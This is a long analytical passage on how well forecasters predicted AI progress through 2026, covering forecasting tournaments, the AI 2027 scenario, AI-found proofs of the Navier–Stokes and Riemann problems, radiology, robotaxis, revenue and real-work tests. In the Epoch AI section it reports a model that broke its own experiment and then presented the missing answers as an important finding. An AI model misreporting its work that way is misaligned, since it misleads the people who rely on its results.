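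Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same questions to AI programs and to its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros and a team of the ten best programs, or bots, answered 99 of the same questions. As Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains, the bots could not see the Pros' answers, and organisers chose the bot team by its results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

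100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The table gives the average score per question.

| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
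| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, still describes the Pros as ahead, but if the teams were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time. Metaculus has better evidence that the best individual humans are still ahead. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, although the number of Pros in the top ten fell from nine in the spring to six in the summer. Most bots also did much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

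The series also shows that a short trend can mislead. The bots fell further behind between late 2024 and mid-2025, so extrapolating from those results would have predicted a widening gap. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls arguing a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI. De Neufville now considers them close to the best humans, but also works with a company that builds them.

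Engineers built the leading systems mainly from general models. Cassi AI's software divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final answer. Such software has become more important. In Metaculus' tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that gave one prompt to OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best simple bot came 18th out of 173. But the specialised systems' advantage may not last. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well AI does on less standard questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

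### The AI 2027 scenario

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

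The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. Grouping the predictions into categories first gives 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider these figures worse indicators.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest benchmarks to improve. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The AI Digest's respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark.

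Whether progress on the 80% time horizon outpaced the forecast depends on which curve is used, because the AI Futures Project mistakenly published a graph with a faster curve than its own model implied. Progress was 66% as fast as the published graph predicted, but 104% as fast as the model implied.

A pace of 65% is still very fast. If it continued, the period from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, under a less demanding definition. Progress can therefore be slower than in *AI 2027* and still much faster than the panel expected. The scenario also shows the course of events its authors considered most likely, which Todd notes came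 earlier than their median, so they would have expected progress to be slower than the scenario more often than not.

AI may now be speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speed-up was smaller than the scenario had predicted. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz put it several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose because METR's estimate includes every cause of faster improvement.

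### Which forecasters came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most, but not all, of the progress figures agree with other sources.

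| Todd's figure | Figure in another source |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath at 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% (Epoch AI) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro at 53% by the end of 2025 | 33% for GPT-5.2 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours in April 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Progress at 70–90% of *AI 2027*'s pace | 65%, later about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo) |

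The largest discrepancy is on LiveCodeBench Pro. On a set of 15 problems, 53% would mean eight solved instead of five, and the two figures may come from different models or different quarterly sets. Both are far above the experts' forecast of 14%. For the time horizon, Todd writes that most people had expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, but that was the public's median. The experts and superforecasters expected slightly more than Mythos achieved in May, so by that measurement alone, AI had not yet beaten their forecasts.

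Todd's ranking of the groups is less well supported. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and in LEAP's survey on AI research, experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. But LEAP's superforecasters expected eight-hour time horizons two years earlier than the experts did, and gave an earlier date for AI to win on ForecastBench. Superforecasters may know forecasting better than AI experts do, which would explain their ForecastBench answer but not their time horizon answer. The two groups gave similar answers to most LEAP questions, so which group looks better can depend on which questions a writer selects.

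How accurate company leaders appear also depends on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public predictions about AI and had settled five by August. Only one of the five came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The four failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger deliberately covers the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure, while Todd's rule of thumb treats it as nearly right.

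Todd's formal forecasts were more accurate than most but had the same bias. Three of the five outcomes fell within the stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too low. The faster progress since 2024 continued, but Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would, so many of the forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one.

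## Forecasts about mathematics

The largest gaps between forecasts and outcomes are in mathematics. One example is the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs, so a guessed answer earns little. AI Forecast Ledger records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of the 42 points, which met the gold-medal standard. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert had given this an 8.6% chance and the median superforecaster 2.3%.

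A year earlier, in 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, in some cases for days. In training, it had received a reward for each proof that Lean verified. Deep Think, by contrast, was a version of the general model Gemini. It worked in ordinary English, explored several lines of reasoning at once and finished within the contest's four and a half hours. OpenAI reached the same score as Deep Think with a general reasoning model.

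Engineers came close to gold with a system built for mathematics, and general models then overtook it, much as GPT-4 had overtaken BloombergGPT. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018, and places the turning point in the summer of 2025.

### Forecasts for famous open problems

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve famous open problems than olympiad problems, which have known solutions. Forecasting questions about open problems usually concern the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

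| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists, under the Clay Institute's rules | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | Same event | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, question opened in 2024 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
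| Metaculus, November 2026 | Resolution of the Riemann hypothesis | Median 2035 |

The first forecast comes from AI Impacts' fourth survey, whose median Todd reports. The example in the survey question matters because many unsolved problems are minor and a few carry a prize.

Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, thought even that rate was too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, Mayland estimates that the problems had been open for about 100 years on average.

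Mayland still gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because of one public statement. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press coverage suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis's timing was almost right, although a different company found the proof.

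Some low forecasts were correct. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by the users clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. It did not happen by then, but an AI system solved one of the problems fourteen months later.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it can.

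The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force to it. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks and speeds up without limit while the fluid's energy stays finite. The hard part is making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, since applying an infinite force is not allowed. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity (internal friction) must all become huge yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

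OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried the model on all six open ones and on some easier questions. One of the easier questions was the counterpart of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents running the model worked together and settled a version of this question in about 50 hours.

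The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the other groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

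The result surprised OpenAI too. "We didn't expect it to solve any," its researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Earlier that summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had described the six problems as equally out of reach for AI and humans. Astra had not solved any of them.

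Specialists in fluid dynamics had more reason than AI experts to expect a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), recent breakthroughs by mathematicians had raised hopes that the problem would soon be solved. A panel of AI experts could have missed this, however much they knew about AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The second proof came ten weeks later. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

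On 20 November, Alpöge announced the claimed proof in a four-page note, without a conventional paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four checks behind the next day's confirmation:

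- the formal statement in the library correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis
- the code compiles without errors
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- several proof-checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof

Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. That check showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code adds no other unproved assumptions.

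These checks established that the proof is correct but did little to explain it. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has written a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them.

Shortly before the announcement, Metaculus's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, and in July it was still in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when asked about such an effort succeeding within 40 days, putting the chance at 0.05% and describing anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

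After that surprise, forecasters began to expect faster progress. On a real-money prediction market, the probability that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. So one possible objection to these successes, that AI solves the problems that happen to suit it and people only then call them important, largely doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

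### How the prize rules affect the forecasts

Neither proof yet counts as solving a Millennium problem under LEAP's question, which requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet the institute approves, must publish the solution. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute decides that the solution merits detailed study, a committee of at least three people examines it.

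If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in June 2027, the two-year wait ends in June 2029. If acceptance and the committee then take one more year, recognition comes in mid-2030 and LEAP's question for 2030 resolves "yes". If the journal and the committee each take six months longer, recognition slips to mid-2031 and the question resolves "no". The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to the prize, and the same interval here would put recognition in 2034.

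Under the rules, the answer for 2027 was almost certain to be no. A journal would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve it almost as soon as the two years were up. Mayland noticed this and gave 2%. A low forecast for 2027 therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster failed to foresee the events of 2026. Someone who foresaw both proofs but ignored the rules and answered 90% would get a Brier score of 0.81, against Mayland's 0.0004.

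Todd describes a forecast of 7% by December 2027 as "woefully off". That is true of the forecast as an estimate of when AI would find a proof. But if Todd was answering LEAP's question, which asked about the same year, 7% was a little too high.

The median of about 20% for 2030 is harder to interpret. One expert might think there is a 40% chance that a journal publishes an AI solution by 2028, and a 50% chance that the institute then finishes in time:

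0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

Another expert might never have read the rules and might think that AI has a 20% chance of finding a proof by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4.4% for the first year, so a proof in 2026 would be a large surprise. The first expert would have been much less surprised. Some panelists mentioned the two-year wait, but readers can't tell from a single percentage how many allowed for it.

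AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked only when tasks like this would be feasible and did not require anyone to certify the result. If the 2024 survey kept that rule, certification does not explain the researchers' median date of 2054, which was more than 25 years too late.

LEAP's question could also stay open for reasons that have little to do with AI's ability. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, and the two-year wait starts only when the proof appears in a suitable outlet. Journals have no established way to referee 17 million lines of code. The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its requirements for an outlet if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, gives no sign that it will hurry. The update acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal checking was much less developed. A computer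 can confirm a proof in a day, but this doesn't help mathematicians understand it sooner, and the update still asks for "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

Even the Navier–Stokes proof might not count as independent AI work under the 2024 Metaculus question, because OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and passed ideas between the agents.

### What produced the proofs

The two proofs fit the broad version of the reuse claim well. Both came from general models, and OpenAI used one model for fluid dynamics, number theory and its other targets.

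They offer much less support for the narrower claim about adaptation with unlabelled data. OpenAI's account gives the date when training began and reports unprecedented results on benchmarks, including mathematics, but doesn't describe the training. Outsiders can't tell whether the model had extra pretraining on mathematical text, as Minerva did, a great deal of reinforcement learning on checked proofs, or both.

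They also cannot separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra computation. Astra had failed on the Millennium problems, and Brown had suggested that more computing power might change that. OpenAI then used a stronger model and ran thousands of copies of it for days. The Navier–Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens and, according to The Pioneer, cost millions of dollars. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving Astra the same prompts and the same number of agents.

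Human work contributed to the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the proof's strategy is closely related to one by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge took up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach about a year before the announcement, with the help of Anthropic's models. They made slow progress until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI's agents later settled the version without a force.

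The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about this work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's results before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster, who had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, asked whether the model had been trained on them and says he got no answer. If it had, some of the model's apparent ability would come from the two mathematicians' work.

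The Riemann proof depended more openly on a person. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes finding two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steering Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then outpaced Alpöge, making dozens of suggestions that Alpöge found astonishing. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to Torres's summary of an earlier *Quanta* report.

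Epoch AI's list of open problems, graded by importance, is a broader sample and shows a more even division. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the list's totals for autumn 2026.

| Grade | Problems posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI alone solved five of the ten problems, and people working with AI solved the other five. The same article reports that AI can solve about 90% of well-defined research problems, based on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the answers are already known. AI solved 20% of the open problems. It can solve a famous problem every few weeks and still fail on most open problems, so a forecaster who looked only at the famous ones would overestimate what AI can do with the rest.

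At least at the final stage, formal checking probably did more to get the proofs recognized quickly than to produce them. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that, until very recently, turning a proof into Lean was extremely tedious. Astra did it in 17 hours. One expert told Quanta Magazine that without the Lean code, experts would have had no reason to take Alpöge's note seriously.

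### Why checkable answers matter

Mathematics suits current AI because a program can check a proof. Besides providing a reward in training, the check lets a laboratory benefit from many attempts at a single problem. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one correct proof in 10,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

and Lean will find it. If the same model proposes 10,000 treatments for a disease and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, about ten will work. But no program can pick them out, and testing the treatments on patients would take years. The model is equally good in both cases, and only the mathematician gets a usable answer in a week.

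A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expects a similar delay within AI research. AI would reach milestones such as finding a better way to pretrain large models later, because they require large experiments, which make feedback much slower.

Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics haven't necessarily underestimated it elsewhere, so raising every forecast by the same amount would be a poor correction. Yudkowsky expects the methods used in mathematics to carry over to anything people can test definitively, which includes much of the work of improving AI. Programming is the clearest case, though a program can pass every test and still do something its users didn't want. Lean's check is more reliable because it establishes that a proof is correct, as long as the theorem is stated correctly.

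## Forecasts about biology, medicine, driving and paid work

In most domains, people have to approve an AI system, buy it and change how they work before its test results matter to anyone else. A high score on a medical exam, for example, doesn't by itself treat patients, whereas a mathematical proof that Lean accepts is already a finished product. Forecasts of test scores and forecasts of use can therefore differ in their errors, with one too low and the other too high, even within one domain.

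### A virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. For one question, participants forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists that had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

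Most of the surveyed experts expected AI to outperform the best team of virologists only after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top-performing virologists. Matching them is not the same as outperforming the best team, but the difference hardly matters when the forecasts were off by five years or more.

Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their domain knowledge didn't help them with this forecast, whereas specialists in fluid dynamics had good reason to expect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This may be because the mathematicians were following progress on the problem itself, while the biologists had to guess how fast language models would improve.

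The AI Digest survey had a similar result. Its respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the risks of its own models during 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Respondents gave 60% and 65% to increases in the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, which also happened. If the three increases were unrelated, these forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of all three happening, so the result is only mild evidence of bias. The ratings are also a company's judgement rather than scores on a fixed test. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

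### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep neural networks practical, said in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His forecast about accuracy has come close to being right, but the implied forecast about jobs has not.

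In an experiment that Nikhil Agarwal and fellow economists published in 2023, a program that read chest X-rays was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists who took part. But showing the radiologists the program's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, so a hospital that bought the program because of its test score might have gained nothing. The predictions didn't help partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

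A large Swedish trial of breast screening, which reported its cancer-detection results in 2025, used AI to help decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, software gave each scan a risk score, and most scans with low scores went to one radiologist instead of two. Among more than 100,000 women, screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that AI can help in ordinary care, though a radiologist still read every scan.

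Demand for radiologists has meanwhile grown. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

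The restriction to images matters because radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. If reading takes half of a radiologist's time and software cuts that half by 44%, the radiologist saves 22% of the working day. A hospital would still need to hire if its number of scans grew by a third. Hospitals also have a reason to test each product separately before relying on it, because in the earlier experiments on medical adaptation a network could be excellent at one disease and poor at another.

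### Driverless taxis

The LEAP panel forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above. A Level 4 car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions and doesn't need anyone ready to take over. The panel's background material put the share at 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, counting only Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent.

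The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland, a superforecaster, forecast 2.2% in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. The two forecasts amount to different guesses about the same growth rate.

| Yearly growth from 0.27% | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.54% | 1.08% | 2.16% |
| Tripling | 0.81% | 2.43% | 7.29% |

Mayland chose doubling based on Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, and extended it to reach 17.3% in 2030. He suspects that the experts saw AI improving quickly and assumed that driverless cars would spread at a similar pace. In his view, capabilities build up quickly but are deployed slowly, because a company has to expand city by city, satisfy one regulator after another and pay for the cars.

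He also considered how he might be wrong. The share could be much higher if regulators were permissive and Tesla turned many existing cars into driverless taxis. A serious accident could lower it by provoking a backlash. The table shows how much a single bad year would matter. If the share tripled in two of the three years and stayed flat in the other, it would reach 2.43%, close to Mayland's forecast and a third of the experts'.

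So far the experts' growth rate looks better. McKinsey's *Where to next?* puts US driverless taxis at more than 450,000 commercial rides a week, a level that Waymo alone had reached by December 2025. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024, so its rides roughly tripled in a year. If total ride-hailing trips stayed about the same, the driverless share rose to around 0.8%.

But that is only one of the three years, and the later two require far more cars. On the same assumption, 7.3% would mean about 4 million rides a week and 2.2% about 1.2 million. Mayland's forecast could easily turn out too low and the experts' too high.

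Measuring the outcome may also be harder than it was in 2024. Waymo publishes fairly clear figures, but Mayland wondered whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would do the same. *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a US national laboratory's review of robotaxi deployment and safety, also cautions that its conclusions depend on the accuracy of other organisations' data.

Forecasts for driving, by contrast, used to be far too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. A decade of such promises is a reason to expect slow growth, but a weaker one now that people in several cities can order a driverless taxi.

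Robots for other work face some of the same obstacles. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* counts the prediction as wrong, because investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, but adds that the doubts about deployment may still prove right. Investors pay for what they expect robots to do later, so the increase is poor evidence that robots are doing useful work now.

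### Revenue and hours of work

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue by a wider margin than they did most benchmark scores. The AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue (the yearly total at the current rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most of these respondents expected AI to advance quickly, so their low revenue forecast is surprising.

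Part of the error came from the survey itself. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and not from December. Epoch AI estimates that the figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, and the same growth from the later figure gives

6.4 × (16 / 4.7) = 21.8

or $21.8 billion. The outdated figure may therefore explain about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest is explained by growth itself, which was 4.8-fold, while many respondents said they were extending a trend of two- to threefold growth a year. Some might have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly did so.

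Revenue forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue is one of the few areas where growth has been faster than the scenario projected. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

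Use of AI, as measured by revenue, doesn't always lag behind forecasts. But revenue measures what customers spend, not the work they get done. A company that pays for a coding assistant and then takes weeks to correct its mistakes adds as much to revenue as one that benefits from it.

Surveys of workers come closer to measuring the work itself. LEAP panelists forecast the percentage of US work hours that a future study would estimate were assisted by generative AI, in a question that *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reproduces for a play-money prediction market. The experts' medians were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd gives the actual figure for 2025 as 5.7% and counts the experts' forecast as another that was too slow.

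The panel's starting figure was later revised from about 2% to about 4.1%, which undermines that conclusion. The experts' forecast of 4% was double the old figure, whereas the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only 39%. If the revised figure is right, AI-assisted work grew more slowly than the panel expected, and the forecast was too low only because the starting figure was too low.

The panel's later forecasts could still prove too low. If the share kept growing by 39% a year, it would reach 11% in 2027 and almost 30% in 2030, compared with the panel's median forecasts of 8% and 18%. But two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and the traders in the prediction market considered 5% to 10% the most likely range for 2027.

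AI assistance with an hour of work also doesn't mean that the hour was automated. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd, who shared that view, thinks they were right. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

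### AI on real assignments

The strongest evidence of a gap between test scores and useful work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that people had already been paid to do, such as product designs, animated advertisements and floor plans. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. A project counts as automated if the AI's work is at least as good.

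When the index appeared, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. The model's work often looked convincing at first sight. One ring design, for instance, was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs around the stone looked crude up close.

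Better models account for only part of the increase. The researchers also gave the newer agents better software, including a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for correction. They allowed Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. The index therefore measures what a well-equipped agent can do, and the change since the first results has several causes.

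Progress can also be fast while scores are still low. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplied the odds by more than seven, and the same increase in odds again would bring the score to 58%. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but a score of 15.8% is no better a basis for concluding that freelance work is safe for decades.

The Remote Labor Index projects also show why a METR time horizon doesn't translate into a share of jobs. AI agents' success rate falls on software tasks as the time a person would need rises, but it didn't fall on these projects. Agents took minutes to finish some digital artwork that would have taken a person hours, but failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. A forecaster who correctly predicted an eight-hour horizon for software would still know little about how many eight-hour design projects AI could complete.

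Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test with five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research. People graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

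In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that they had done 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who didn't notice the error would have published a false result, so someone had to examine the whole experiment before using any of it.

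In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Their benchmark results gave no reason to expect this gap, because the two were about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

No model met the standard partly because of how Epoch AI selected the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If a team drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The scores on individual requirements are better evidence of how close the models are to meeting the standard.

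These results are compatible with much more enthusiastic accounts of the same models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. This definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs as a whole, since using a computer is only one part of those jobs.

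### The cost of checking

Much of the difference between fast and slow domains comes down to how long it takes a person to check AI's work. Suppose a job takes a professional T hours. AI attempts it first and succeeds with probability p. The professional spends c hours checking the result and does the job from scratch if the AI has failed. The average time is then

c + (1 − p) × T

which is less than T only if p is greater than c/T.

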